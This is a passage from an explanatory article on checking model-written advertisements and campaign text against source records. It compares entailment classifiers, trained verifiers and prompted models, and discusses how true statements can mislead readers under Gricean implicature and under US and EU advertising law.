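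Those are good results, but the task was fairly easy because each claim had an article written specifically about it. The specification sheet has no paragraph about "Ready for any weather". The relevant entry is "IPX4", which shares no words with the claim, so a search that relies on similarity could miss it.

The other danger is cutting source documents in the wrong place. If a cut falls after "Battery 30 hours", the condition "with noise cancelling off" ends up in the next passage, and the verifier sees an unqualified 30 hours. Splitting the advertisement carefully does not prevent this error. Product records are best left whole, and in longer documents each passage should overlap with its neighbours.

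### A closed source or the open web

A checker can give the verifier a fixed set of documents or have it search the web. A study by DeVerna and colleagues is now commonly cited in support of using a fixed set. They asked 15 language models to predict PolitiFact's ratings of about 6,000 claims, on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models by macro F1, which accounts for both wrongly given and missed ratings at each point on the scale, then averages the six results. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the best set-up scored 0.90 with curated summaries and 0.27 without them.

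DeVerna and colleagues ended every summary with PolitiFact's own verdict, and the models nearly always received the right summary, so they could copy the answer. The 0.90 result therefore shows that models can find and use a ready-made verdict, but it is weak evidence that they can weigh curated facts and reach a verdict themselves, as they would have to do with a product record.

The comparison with web search is also closer than the headline suggests. Search alone raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, to roughly 0.77, partly because it often led to the same answers. 46% of the model's responses linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim. Google's search-enabled models hardly cited anything and scored lower than the versions without search. All these models are now old, and current ones search far better. The more lasting lesson is that a verifier's score depends heavily on whether it gets the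 right document.

The better reasons to prefer a closed source for persuasive text are that the checker can repeat the check with the same evidence and that somebody is responsible for each entry. A web search for the headphones might return a review of last year's model, or a retailer's page that has copied the advertisement being checked. But only a search can test "the longest battery life in its class" or show that a journal has retracted a cited study. A sensible arrangement is to base the verdict on the closed source and use the web to raise questions for a person to answer.

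### Evidence for each part of a claim

If a sentence contains several claims, the checker can give the verifier the same evidence for all of them or find separate evidence for each. Akhter and colleagues tested both. They took 399 complicated claims from Twitter, split them into 1,169 parts, and had annotators judge each part and mark the sentences in news articles that supported their judgment. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether each full claim was true or false.

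| What the model received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim with all its evidence | 0.564 |
| The parts with human verdicts, each followed by all the evidence | 0.587 |
| The parts with human verdicts, each followed by its own evidence | 0.627 |
| The parts without verdicts, each followed by its own evidence | 0.549 |

Splitting a claim gave a statistically significant gain in F1 only when each part came with its own matching evidence. Even then, without the human verdicts on the parts, the model did slightly worse than with the unsplit claim (last row). In practice, an automated verifier has to supply those verdicts. When Qwen3-14B did so, the score was 0.596 with matching evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence.

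Other results suggest that splitting helps little when every part gets the same document. On MMM-Fact, a large collection of fact-checked claims, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried it with ten verifiers on 12 sets of claims and documents. No verifier's average score changed by more than half a point out of 100.

Splitting the text into claims is still worthwhile when the source is a short product record, because the editor can then see which words to fix. When a campaign statement draws on a biography, a platform and two studies, the checker should search these sources separately for each claim.

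### Entailment classifiers

Once the evidence is in place, the checker needs a verifier. The oldest of the three main kinds is the entailment classifier. It takes a passage from the source and a claim, and outputs three probabilities that add up to one: that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither, which researchers call "neutral". These outcomes correspond closely to supported, contradicted and not found.

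HallDetect, which Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) present in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, shows how such a classifier fits into a full checker:

1. A language model copies the claims out of the text word for word, so that it does not quietly correct them.
2. The program cuts the source into passages at five sizes, from the whole document down to sixteenths. This gives at most 31 passages.
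3. The classifier, a version of the model DeBERTa with 435 million parameters, compares every claim with every passage.
4. For each claim, the program takes the highest entailment probability from any passage and subtracts the highest contradiction probability from any passage.

In symbols, the score of claim $c$ over the passages $k$ is

$$\text{Score}(c) = \max_k P(\text{entailment} \mid k, c) - \max_k P(\text{contradiction} \mid k, c)$$

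The two maxima can come from different passages. For the headphones, suppose the passage "30 hours with noise cancelling off" entails the claim "The battery lasts 30 hours" with probability 0.9, and "20 hours with it on" contradicts that claim with probability 0.7 (both numbers are invented). The claim's score is then 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, low enough to make a reviewer look again.

HallDetect then combines the scores of all $n$ claims into one number for the text:

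$$\text{FED} = 1 - \sqrt[n]{\text{Score}(c_1) \times \dots \times \text{Score}(c_n)}$$

The program sets FED to 1 if any claim scores zero or less, and it flags the text when FED exceeds 0.5. "Ready for any weather" would presumably get a negative score and flag the whole advertisement. Suppose an editor deletes that line, leaving the battery claim with a score of 0.2 and the other two claims with 0.9 and 0.8. FED is then 0.48, and the advertisement just passes. If the battery claim had scored 0.1, FED would be 0.58 and the program would flag the advertisement. Because a small change in the classifier's confidence can decide the outcome, an editor will usually find the separate claim scores more useful than FED.

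The classifier needs little computing power. It writes no text, uses less than one gigabyte of graphics memory, and makes at most 31 quick comparisons per claim. But Oukelmoun and colleagues did not measure running time, and step 1 still requires a language model. The classifier can identify the passage with the highest probability, but it does not explain its result, so a reviewer has to work out what is wrong.

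### Small models trained to check claims

The second kind of verifier is a small language model trained specifically for this task. Later models of this kind followed the design of MiniCheck, from 2024. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 35,000 examples written by a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B. It takes a document and a claim and returns a verdict of supported or unsupported, with no explanation. Models of this type estimate the probability that the document supports the claim, so the user can choose how high that probability must be for a claim to count as supported. A threshold of 0.5 is the obvious choice, but a seller who worries more about false claims than unnecessary reviews could raise it to 0.8.

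FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter model built by Si and colleagues, takes the same input but writes out its reasoning and a short explanation before giving the verdict. They trained it in two stages. For the first, a larger model wrote reasoning, explanations and verdicts for existing examples. Si and colleagues removed examples with wrong verdicts, those whose explanations did not make the right verdict more likely, and those that helped little with other kinds of text. This left 28,000 of the 52,000 examples for training. In the second stage, they rewarded FaithLens for correct verdicts and for explanations that enabled a weaker, untrained model to reach the correct verdict.

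The second reward is a clever way to measure whether an explanation is useful without anyone having to grade the prose. But Si and colleagues rated the final explanations only when the verdict was correct. A reviewer would also want to know what the explanations are like when the verdict is wrong, because a fluent argument for a wrong verdict is harder to dismiss than the word "unsupported" alone.

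FaithLens states its verdict in words, so it has no threshold to adjust in normal use. Its main attraction is the price. Si and colleagues compared what it cost to check about 1,200 claims:

| Verifier | Cost |
|---|---|
| FaithLens | $0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | $11.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.30 |

At these rates, a shop would pay about $4 with FaithLens or $640 with GPT-5.2 to check 10,000 advertisements with five claims each. Product records are shorter than most of the documents in that test, so the real bills would probably be lower. Even $640 is small compared with the cost of human review, so accuracy matters more than price when choosing a verifier.

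### General models that quote their evidence

The third kind of verifier is a general language model with written instructions. It is the easiest to set up, since it needs no training. The input can include the whole record, the whole advertisement and the seller's rules. The instructions determine the output, which is usually a verdict, a quotation and a reason.

The script checker that Agarwaal and colleagues describe is a version of Claude Sonnet. For the suitcase, it quoted the adjectives in the record and flagged "unbreakable" as an absolute claim that was not in the source. The script for a pair of earbuds included the claim that they "block it all with intelligent AI noise cancellation". The listing claimed only that they filter out background noise and block it on calls. The checker flagged the line, a model rewrote it as "block background noise on calls", and the checker accepted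 the new version.

Both errors exaggerate something true, so the instructions have to say how strictly to read the source. In *AdSpark* (2026), a dataset of product video advertisements, a model reviews the plan for each advertisement before the video is generated. It is instructed to reject unsupported functions, numerical claims, product properties and commercial benefits. Listing the types helps because a model looking for false "facts" might miss a benefit such as "saves you an hour a day".

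A prompted model has no numerical threshold unless the user asks for a score, so the wording of the instructions determines how strictly it judges each claim. This makes the verifier flexible but harder to keep constant. If a supplier updates the model without renaming it, as Agarwaal and colleagues warn may happen with some of the models they used, the same instructions may produce different verdicts.

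When the model has to quote the source, an ordinary program can check that the quoted words appear there. If they don't, the model made them up and its verdict can't be trusted. A reviewer still has to judge whether a genuine quotation supports the claim, but that takes seconds.

### Rules for numbers and attributes

Some comparisons need no language model. A program can extract "30" and "hours" from a claim, find the battery entry, convert the units if necessary and compare the two figures. The difficult part is the small words around the number. For the headphones, with recorded figures of 20 and 30 hours, the rules might look like this:

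| Wording | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "30 hours" | some recorded figure equals 30 | pass, with noise cancelling off |
| "up to 30 hours" | the highest figure is at least 30 | pass |
| "over 30 hours" | the highest figure is more than 30 | fail |
| "at least 30 hours" | the lowest figure is at least 30 | fail |

Sellers also need a rule for rounded numbers. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes how Wu and colleagues checked the generated property descriptions in their study *AI Realtor*. They divided the facts about a house into hard attributes, such as the number of bathrooms, which a description must get exactly right, and soft ones, such as the address, for which a rough match is enough. One human estate agent had written "nearly 2,000 (1,828)" square feet, and the check counted this as an error. The rounded figure is 9% too high, but the exact one appears beside it. *Beyond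 Surface Alignment* calls it debatable whether such wording is a true error, but notes that some buyers complained about it. A seller has to set a tolerance in advance, and it should probably be smaller when rounding favours the seller.

*Toolflation* extends the rule-based approach from numbers to features. It uses a fixed list of 12 data fields, such as price and rating, and a language model marks which of them are claimed in a description. A program then counts the claimed fields that are missing from the evidence. This count of unsupported claims is the size of $K \setminus E$, where $K$ is the set of claimed fields and $E$ is the set of fields in the evidence. The language model only reads the description and never judges whether a claim is true. Two models from different companies agreed on at least 97% of those readings.

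The program also compares $K$ with a second set, $D$, the fields that the tool returned for at least 15 of 30 test products or accounts. A seller whose sample record included a rating had grounds to claim that the tool returns ratings, even if it usually didn't. The first comparison measures whether the seller was honest, and the second measures whether the buyer gets what the description promises. Most shops have data only for the first comparison.

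Evaluators must also decide how much a failed rule should count. *AdProducer* caps an advertising plan's score at 0.25 if a value stated in the plan contradicts the verified facts, however good the rest of the plan is. That seems right for sales text, where attractive writing does not make up for a misstated battery life.

### Two verdicts or three

FaithLens and MiniCheck each give a claim one of two verdicts. Si and colleagues call a claim faithful if an ordinary reader would agree with the statement "According to the document, this claim is true". All other claims get the second verdict, including those that contradict the document and those that can't be verified from it. Si and colleagues explain that a model with more verdicts would be hard to train and compare because existing datasets share no finer set of categories.

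Other work uses different criteria. *HAD* (2025), which sorts hallucinations into types, counts an error as a contradiction of the input only if the input alone can refute it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes labelling instructions for general questions that do not count a detail as a hallucination merely because it is absent from the reference answer. Those instructions make sense for such questions. If someone asks for the capital of France and the answer adds a correct remark about the Seine, a labeller should not mark it down because the reference contains only "Paris".

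The same convention would work badly for advertising, because product records list what a product has and rarely what it lacks. A model could claim that the headphones fold, charge wirelessly and were tested by audiologists without contradicting anything in their record. A record with three entries can contradict claims about only three subjects. The more a model invents, the further it tends to stray from those subjects, which makes a contradiction less likely. Contradictions were already rare in the general text that Song and colleagues checked.

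A two-way verifier like FaithLens catches these invented claims because it rejects whatever it can't confirm. But it doesn't separate claims that should be deleted from those that someone should ask about, such as whether the headphones fold flat. Three verdicts are therefore better when a person will act on the result, while two are enough when a program just blocks the text.

Systems that average scores over many claims can miss invented ones. HallDetect gives a claim that the source doesn't cover a score near zero. If a text has 19 claims that score 0.9 and one invented claim that scores −0.01, the program flags the text. If the invented claim scores +0.01 instead, FED is only 0.28 and the text passes, even though the difference between the two scores is noise. A checker for sales text should therefore act on each "not found" result separately instead of averaging it with other scores.

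Some verifiers also avoid the third verdict. In the study by Akhter and colleagues, Qwen3-14B called 16% of the parts unverified, while a smaller model did so for 35%. The researchers argue that abstaining does less damage than a confident mistake, but their results don't clearly show this, since the two models led to similar final scores with matching evidence (0.596 and 0.584). The argument is stronger for an advertisement, because the person who receives a "not found" can look for the missing evidence.

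### The fixed-list rule

The strictest approach is to reject a text if it makes any claim that is not in the source. *Design Your Ad* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of advertising images and texts from the Chinese retailer JD.com and a model that generates new ones. The seller provides a short list of selling points for each product. Human raters judging the generated texts had to reject any that included a selling point not on the list.

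In one example, an educational device has four listed selling points, including "Smart Eye Care Mode" and "course synchronization". The generated text offered "Blue Light Protection", which the raters' guidelines reject. The rule does not allow even a lenient verifier to infer this feature from the eye care mode, though it may well be what the mode provides. In a second example, a sealant's listed selling point was "Resists Discoloration", but the generated text said "Permanently Resists Discoloration". This was rejected as an exaggerated claim because of the added word.

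People can apply the rule quickly and consistently because they don't have to know anything about sealants or decide how much inference is reasonable. Xu and colleagues used a similar standard to filter their training data, removing real advertisements whose text could not be inferred from the selling points. They also told the model to use only words from the list.

The rule can lead to dull writing. A model can follow it perfectly by printing the list of selling points, so the guidelines also prohibit copying them directly, which leaves rather little room between copying and inventing. The rule also makes the check depend entirely on the list. If a seller enters "30-hour battery" as a selling point, every advertisement can use it without mentioning noise cancelling, even though a verifier with the full record might have questioned the claim. The rule works best when the list keeps each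 figure together with its conditions and someone has checked the list against the specification sheet.

### Verdicts for the headphones

A verifier with the full product record and instructions to quote its evidence should return something like this:

| Claim | Quoted evidence | Verdict | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery lasts 30 hours | "30 hours with noise cancelling off" | supported | the claim omits the condition |
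| The headphones have active noise cancelling | "20 hours with it on" | supported | "active" is an inference |
| The headphones contain recycled plastic | "Ear-cup shell 35% recycled plastic" | supported | only one part contains it |
| The headphones can withstand any weather | "splashes only" | contradicted | none |

The last verdict depends on the two words in brackets in the record. If the record said just "IPX4", as many would, the verifier would have to know that this rating covers splashing water and not heavy rain to see the contradiction. *HAD*'s definition allows no outside knowledge, so the claim would not count as a contradiction under it. It seems reasonable to let the verifier use published technical standards, and the simplest way is to add their definitions to the source material, so that the verifier can still quote its evidence.

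The word "active" is a smaller problem of the same kind. The fixed-list rule would reject it, but a general model would almost certainly accept it. A seller loses nothing by adding it to the record.

The battery claim is the hardest. Under strict entailment, "30 hours with noise cancelling off" doesn't guarantee "The battery lasts 30 hours", because the claim leaves out the condition and the same record gives a case in which it is false. Under the looser test that Si and colleagues use, most readers would probably agree that according to the record the battery lasts 30 hours, though some would add "if you switch off the noise cancelling". Two good verifiers could therefore reach different but defensible verdicts.

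"Supported" is the better choice here, because manufacturers commonly quote a best-case figure and the record does contain it. But the verifier should also be told, in one more line of the instructions, to report any condition in the evidence that the claim omits. For the battery, it would report "noise cancelling off", and an editor who compares that with the second line of the advertisement can see the problem.

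## How text made of true statements misleads

The source supports both "30 hours of battery" and "Active noise cancelling" in the headphone advertisement, but readers who combine the two lines may conclude that the battery lasts 30 hours with noise cancelling on, when it actually lasts 20. A more accurate verifier would not have prevented this, because both verdicts were correct.

### From what a text states to what readers conclude

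The standard account is by the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that people in a conversation usually cooperate to some extent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains, his Cooperative Principle tells speakers to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Under it he placed more specific rules, or maxims. *Grice's System*, a course handout, lists them in four groups:

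- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Listeners assume that speakers follow these maxims. When a remark seems to break one, they look for an interpretation that doesn't. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The remark would be pointless if the garage were shut, so the driver concludes that it is open and sells petrol. This conclusion, which the passer-by implied but did not state, is called an implicature.

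A reader of the headphone advertisement can reason in the same way:

1. The advertisement gives one battery figure and lists noise cancelling as a feature.
2. The seller is presumably telling buyers what they need to know.
3. A seller who knew that noise cancelling cuts the battery life by a third would then have mentioned it.
4. The advertisement doesn't mention it, so the 30 hours must apply with noise cancelling on.

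Few readers go through these steps consciously, but the steps show that the two lines obey the maxims of Quality and break the first maxim of Quantity. Claim-by-claim checking enforces something close to the maxims of Quality. A verifier that receives one claim at a time can't easily detect a breach of Quantity, because whether a text is informative enough depends on the rest of the text and on what the reader wants to know.

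Speakers can also cancel an implicature. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who says that a thing looks red may suggest doubt about its colour, but can add that they don't mean to suggest any. Editors can use this to tell misleading lines from false ones, by adding the missing fact and checking whether the result contradicts itself. "30 hours of battery, but only with noise cancelling off" is disappointing but consistent, so the original line was misleading. "Ready for any weather, but only splashes" contradicts itself, so that line was false.

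Some implicatures come from a single word. The University of Washington handout *Grice* gives the example "She is poor, but she is honest", in which "but" suggests a contrast between poverty and honesty. "So" similarly suggests that one thing follows from another. A splitter that turns such a sentence into two atomic claims usually drops the connecting word.

### Misleading without lying

Philosophers distinguish lying from misleading by whether the falsehood is stated or implied. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, draw a similar line between explicit and implicit deception. In both, a speaker tries to make someone believe a claim that the speaker thinks is false. In explicit deception, the claim is part of what the words mean, while in implicit deception the speaker relies on the listener to infer it. For example, Bob asks where Jim is, and Alice answers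 that she saw him in the cafeteria. If she also saw him leave, her answer is true but deceives Bob into thinking Jim is still there.

Many people feel that misleading someone with true statements is less bad than lying. The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that it generally isn't. In her best-known example, a man wants to kill a guest who has a severe peanut allergy, so he cooks the meal in peanut oil. When she asks, he replies that he didn't put any peanuts in. It would be strange to think better of him because his answer was true.

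Using true statements to mislead is called paltering. *When intents to educate can misinform* gives an example from negotiation research, in which an executive has found only one suitable candidate for a job. To weaken the candidate's bargaining position, the executive mentions that the job is in great demand among "impressive individuals". Those people did apply, but their credentials didn't fit the job. The candidate assumes they are impressive in ways relevant to the job.

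It is hard to say whether a language model that writes an advertisement intends anything, but a checker doesn't need to know this to judge whether the advertisement misleads. In *An Empirical Procedure to Evaluate Misinformation Rejection and Deception in Mediated Communication Contexts*, Paquin, Boudewyns and colleagues (2022) set three conditions for misleading someone about $P$: $P$ is false, the communicator represents it as true, and the audience believes it for that reason. Deceiving also requires that the communicator does not believe $P$ and intends the audience to believe it. Staying silent can count as representing $P$ as true, but only if the communicator had some obligation to disclose the facts.

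People mislead by accident too. *Misleading Health Consumers Through Violations of Communicative Norms* examines the American Diabetes Association's "Diabetes Myths" page. Calling a statement a myth implies it is clearly false, but the statements on the page were false only in a limited sense. The effect can resemble paltering even though the page was meant to educate.

Russo, Metcalf and Stephens distinguish fraud, falsity and misleadingness as three views of what is wrong with an advertisement. Roughly, fraud concerns the advertiser's intent, falsity concerns the message, and misleadingness concerns the beliefs of the people who see it. Claim-by-claim checking tests for falsity.

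### Six common patterns

Manoj Hastak and Michael Mazis classified truthful but misleading claims in *Deception by Implication* (2011). Their categories include omitted facts, confusing words, misleading sources, and claims about one property that lead buyers to a false conclusion about another. The six patterns below overlap with theirs but are based on what a checker can look for in a text.

The simplest way to mislead with true statements is to omit a qualifier. A US lawyer named Zauderer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. His ad didn't mention that they would still owe costs, such as court charges, and most people don't know that lawyers distinguish fees from costs. "30 hours of battery" likewise omits the condition under which it is true. The half-truth doctrine in US securities law covers such omissions. Companies have some freedom to stay silent,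 but when they do speak, they may not omit material facts needed to keep their statements from misleading (Langevoort, 2025).

Juxtaposing two claims can imply a third that neither states. Labels for Listerine mouthwash had "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly above a list of uses that included colds and sore throats. US regulators found that the label implied Listerine could prevent or cure colds because it kills germs.

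An irrelevant comparison makes an ordinary property look like an advantage. An article on Trellis, a news site on sustainable business, gives the example of products labelled "CFC-free". Ozone-depleting CFCs have been illegal since the late 1980s, so rival products don't contain them either. The article reports a survey of environmental claims in which 4% of the claims were irrelevant. A verifier with a full list of ingredients would mark "CFC-free" as supported and miss that it is misleading, because the list doesn't include the legal ban.

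A text that uses selective evidence cites real findings without disclosing how they were chosen. The manufacturer Litton advertised survey results from service technicians, and fine print disclosed that the surveys covered only agencies Litton had authorised. Regulators held that the fine print was not enough to correct the headline. A fundraising appeal can mislead in the same way by citing the one study out of five that found a benefit. If the briefing contains only that study, the claim will pass a check against it.

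A vague reference to research lends authority without stating a particular finding. The drug company Amarin wanted to tell doctors that "supportive but not conclusive" research shows that certain omega-3 fatty acids may reduce the risk of heart disease. *An Uninformative Truth* points out that "may reduce" here logically means only "may or may not reduce". The statement would be true whatever the research had found. The longer wording would almost certainly persuade fewer doctors, so the original's persuasive force comes from something it doesn't assert.

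Finally, a correct number can mislead readers about size. Xie, Cavallero and Cheng discuss a package label that offers "50 percent more recycled content than before". A rise from 2% to 3% would make that claim true. Similarly, campaign text could truthfully say that burglary has doubled in a village that had one burglary last year and two this year. A program that checks the arithmetic will confirm both claims. To detect the problem, it would have to compare the relative change with the absolute one.

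These patterns don't have a recognisable style. Gröndahl and Asokan reviewed studies that tried to detect deception from writing style and found no evidence that deception leaves a stylistic trace that holds across subjects. They recommend comparing the content of texts instead. For an advertisement, that means looking for information in the source that the advertisement leaves out.

### What readers take away

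Experiments suggest that people mostly keep assuming that advertisements tell them everything relevant, even though they know that sellers are not neutral.

In 1977 the psychologist Richard Harris played students recorded commercials for invented products. One invited listeners to get through a whole winter without colds and then told them to take Eradicold pills, but never stated that the pills prevent colds. Students tended to accept such implied claims as true, much as they did stated ones. A warning not to treat implications as facts helped but did not solve the problem.

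In 1988, Raymond Burke and colleagues studied advertisements for pain relievers by comparing people who saw questionable claims with people who saw accurate information or none. People already have beliefs about painkillers, so a researcher who surveyed only those who saw the questionable claims would wrongly attribute all their false beliefs to the advertisements. The questionable claims increased false beliefs even when they only implied something untrue.

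Who gets misled depends on how carefully people read. *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims* (Johar, 1995) reports two experiments on incomplete comparisons, such as "longer battery life" without saying longer than what, and claims with easily overlooked qualifications. Consumers who cared about the product tended to complete the comparison themselves and be deceived. Only those who cared less were deceived by the claims with qualifications, because they didn't read closely enough to notice them.

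A seller therefore can't assume that attentive customers won't be misled. Someone comparing headphones for a long trip will combine the battery line with the noise-cancelling line. A footnote would probably help that buyer but do little for one who glances at the page.

Johar's work also shows how a study can exaggerate the effect. The less interested consumers sometimes completed a comparison only when the researcher asked about it, so it looked as if the advertisement had deceived them. Harris and colleagues hid 16 real slogans in a story and tested 103 students on both recall and multiple-choice questions. Worried about a similar problem, they then ran follow-ups with one measure each to see whether the two had interfered with each other.

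*Artful Paltering* (Todd Rogers and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, in negotiation. Paltering was common, and many negotiators preferred it to outright lying. It could win them a better deal than honesty did, but with a higher risk of deadlock and of damage to their reputation. People who paltered focused on the truth of their statements, while the people they misled focused on the false impression. A copywriter or campaign manager who approves a misleading text may therefore sincerely think it honest, which is a good reason to have someone else read it.

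### How US regulators judge an advertisement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983) considers an advertisement deceptive, according to its policy statement on deception, if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they buy or do. The Commission does not have to show that anyone was actually deceived.

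The meaning of an express claim is settled by its words. To interpret an implied claim, the Commission considers the whole document, which phrases appear next to each other, and the nature of the claim and the transaction. If that isn't enough, it uses surveys, expert opinion or other outside evidence. The policy statement quotes a 1963 court decision that regulators should view "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately".

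Under the policy, if an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. Accurate text lower down may not correct a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline. The Commission presumes that express claims, implied claims the seller meant to make, and claims about health, safety, cost or performance are material. A claim about battery life would qualify, but one about the share of recycled plastic in an ear cup might need evidence that buyers care.

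The policy also covers substantiation, the requirement that a seller have evidence for a claim. The reasoning is that most advertisements that make an objective claim also imply that the advertiser has grounds for it, so an advertiser without grounds has misled people even if the claim later proves true. The law firm Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) still lists substantiation of all material claims among the basic rules.

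This makes a "not found" verdict on model-written text more serious than it looks. A seller who published "folds flat" without checking had no reasonable basis for the claim, even if the headphones do fold flat.

### Kraft's five ounces of milk

The Seventh Circuit's *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992) shows how a text can mislead even when every sentence in it is defensible. In the 1980s Kraft was losing customers to cheaper imitation cheese slices, so it ran advertisements saying that each Kraft Single contained, or was made from, five ounces of milk. Kraft did use that much milk for each slice, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. Most imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as Kraft's.

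The Commission accused Kraft of implying that a slice has as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and that Kraft's slices have more calcium than most imitations. One television script read, "Imitation slices use hardly any milk. But Kraft has five ounces per slice," and continued, "So her little bones get calcium they need to grow." The Commission's analysis relied partly on the words "so," which linked the milk to the calcium, and "but," which helped to make the comparison with imitation slices. The pictures also contributed to the implication by showing milk rising to a five-ounce mark on a glass.

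Kraft changed the script twice. In January 1986 it replaced "has five ounces" with "is made from five ounces", which was more accurate. In March 1987 it added in small print that a slice has 70% of the calcium in five ounces of milk. The judge who first heard the case found these changes confusing and too inconspicuous to correct the impression. A program that checked only the words would probably have passed the final version, because it would have given the small print the same weight as the slogan.

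A second set of advertisements showed schoolchildren posing for a class photo and did not mention imitation slices. The Commission found that these still implied that a slice had the calcium of five ounces of milk. But it rejected the first judge's finding that they implied superiority over imitations, because they made no comparison and the outside evidence did not support that reading. So the Commission did not assume that every advertisement in a campaign implies the same things.

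Kraft and the Commission also disagreed about whether the missing 30% of the calcium mattered to buyers. Kraft cited a survey in which only 1.7% of respondents said they would stop buying the slices if they learned about the loss. The Commission pointed to Kraft's own research, in which 71% rated calcium as very or extremely important to their decision. It also noted that Kraft kept running the advertisements after warnings from a television network, its advertising agency and others. The court upheld the Commission's order.

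### Puffery, and the European rules

Sellers may still praise their products. The FTC generally does not pursue subjective claims, such as those about taste or appearance, or exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. "The sound you deserve" is safe because it fits both categories. But context can change this. When a company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the Commission refused to treat the phrase as puffery because it appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable.

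Vague praise can affect choices even when nobody could prove it false. *Customer Confusion Audits* (Willis, Hastak and King, 2018) describes an experiment in which people chose the cheapest credit card more often when phrases such as "low fees" and "low APR" (annual interest rate) were removed from the marketing. This result casts doubt on the assumption, built into most claim checkers, that discarding vague phrases loses nothing important.

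Under Article 6 of the European Union's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a commercial practice can be misleading even if the information is factually correct. Its overall presentation must be likely to deceive the average consumer, and the practice must be likely to cause them to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Commercial Practices, Misleading* describes the same test for practices that cause confusion with a competitor's products.

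Article 7 prohibits sellers from leaving out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or hiding it in unclear wording. The directive allows for limits of space and time, so a 15-second video need not contain the full specification sheet, but it may have room for "20 hours with noise cancelling on". The directive also permits the common practice of making exaggerated statements that nobody is meant to take literally.

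### Elections, causes and charities

Most of these rules apply only to commerce. In the US, the FTC Act covers practices in trade, while the First Amendment gives political speech much stronger protection. The Kraft opinion notes that regulation is less likely to discourage honest advertising than honest political debate. States have struggled to punish even plain lies in campaigns. In 2016, for example, a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false campaign statements. Campaign statements that mislead through true sentences are even harder to punish.

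The UK reaches a similar result through different rules. The Advertising Standards Authority applies its code to the impression an advertisement gives as well as to its wording. The ASA's *Misleading advertising* guidance cites a 2024 ruling against a casino game whose advertisements suggested that players could win real money. But the code exempts advertisements whose main purpose is to influence voters in an election or referendum. Election law prohibits false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, and doesn't cover a misleading statistic about hospital waiting times.

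Advocacy is harder to classify because a company that comments on climate policy may be selling something, taking part in a public debate, or both. Shanor and Light (2022), in *Greenwashing and the First Amendment*, therefore treat political speech by commercial actors as a separate problem.

Rules against misleading people are stricter for charity appeals than for campaign statements. In *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sue fundraisers for fraud because they had led donors to believe that a significant part of each gift would go to veterans, while keeping 85% for themselves. The UK's Code of Fundraising Practice prohibits misleading donors by omission or exaggeration as well as by inaccuracy.

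The same model could therefore write two equally misleading texts from different source material, and only the one for headphones would probably break the law. A campaign that wants its statements checked for net impression has to adopt that standard voluntarily.

### Whose reading counts

This assumes that someone can tell what a text implies. Kraft argued that regulators can't, because implied claims are not on the page and people read advertisements differently depending on their education, surroundings and experience of the product. A commissioner who already has a complaint naming the alleged implication will find it easy to see. The same is true of a language model told to look for misleading implications.

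Kraft also warned that if companies can't predict which implications regulators will find, they will avoid factual comparisons and make pleasant advertisements with no content. This objection applies even more directly to automated checking. A checker that penalized every implied claim would push writers towards lines like "The sound you deserve", and buyers would learn less.

It would also condemn ordinary emphasis. A charity may open its appeal with one child who recovered, and a candidate may list three successes before mentioning a failure. Each choice affects what readers believe, but a text that gave every fact equal weight would be hard to read. The FTC states that not every omission is deceptive, even if the missing information would help consumers.

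The "reasonable consumer" standard is meant to separate these cases. The policy statement quotes a 1963 decision about Danish pastry. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker elsewhere can still use the name. But it is enough if an advertisement misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", and the policy statement gives no percentage for that. The standard also changes with the audience. Regulators judge an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, and one aimed at terminally ill people by how an ordinary member of that group would respond.

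The Commission has sometimes admitted that it couldn't tell what buyers would assume. In one case, its lawyers alleged that shops in Alaska misled buyers by selling unmarked craft products, because buyers would assume that Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The Commission dismissed the complaint because nobody had shown that buyers assumed this.

Surveys can supply that evidence. In a copy test, researchers show people an advertisement and ask what it tells them. Willis and colleagues describe a stronger design, the survey experiment, in which a control group sees the same advertisement with the suspect part corrected or removed. For the headphones, the control version could read "30 hours of battery, 20 with noise cancelling on". If $p_T$ is the share of people who believe in 30 hours with noise cancelling after seeing the original, and $p_C$ is the share after seeing the control, the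 effect of the wording is

$$\text{net effect} = p_T - p_C$$

Suppose 48% of the first group and 12% of the second believe the false conclusion (both figures are invented). The wording then misleads about 36% of readers. The other 12% would have been wrong anyway, perhaps because they read carelessly or guessed.

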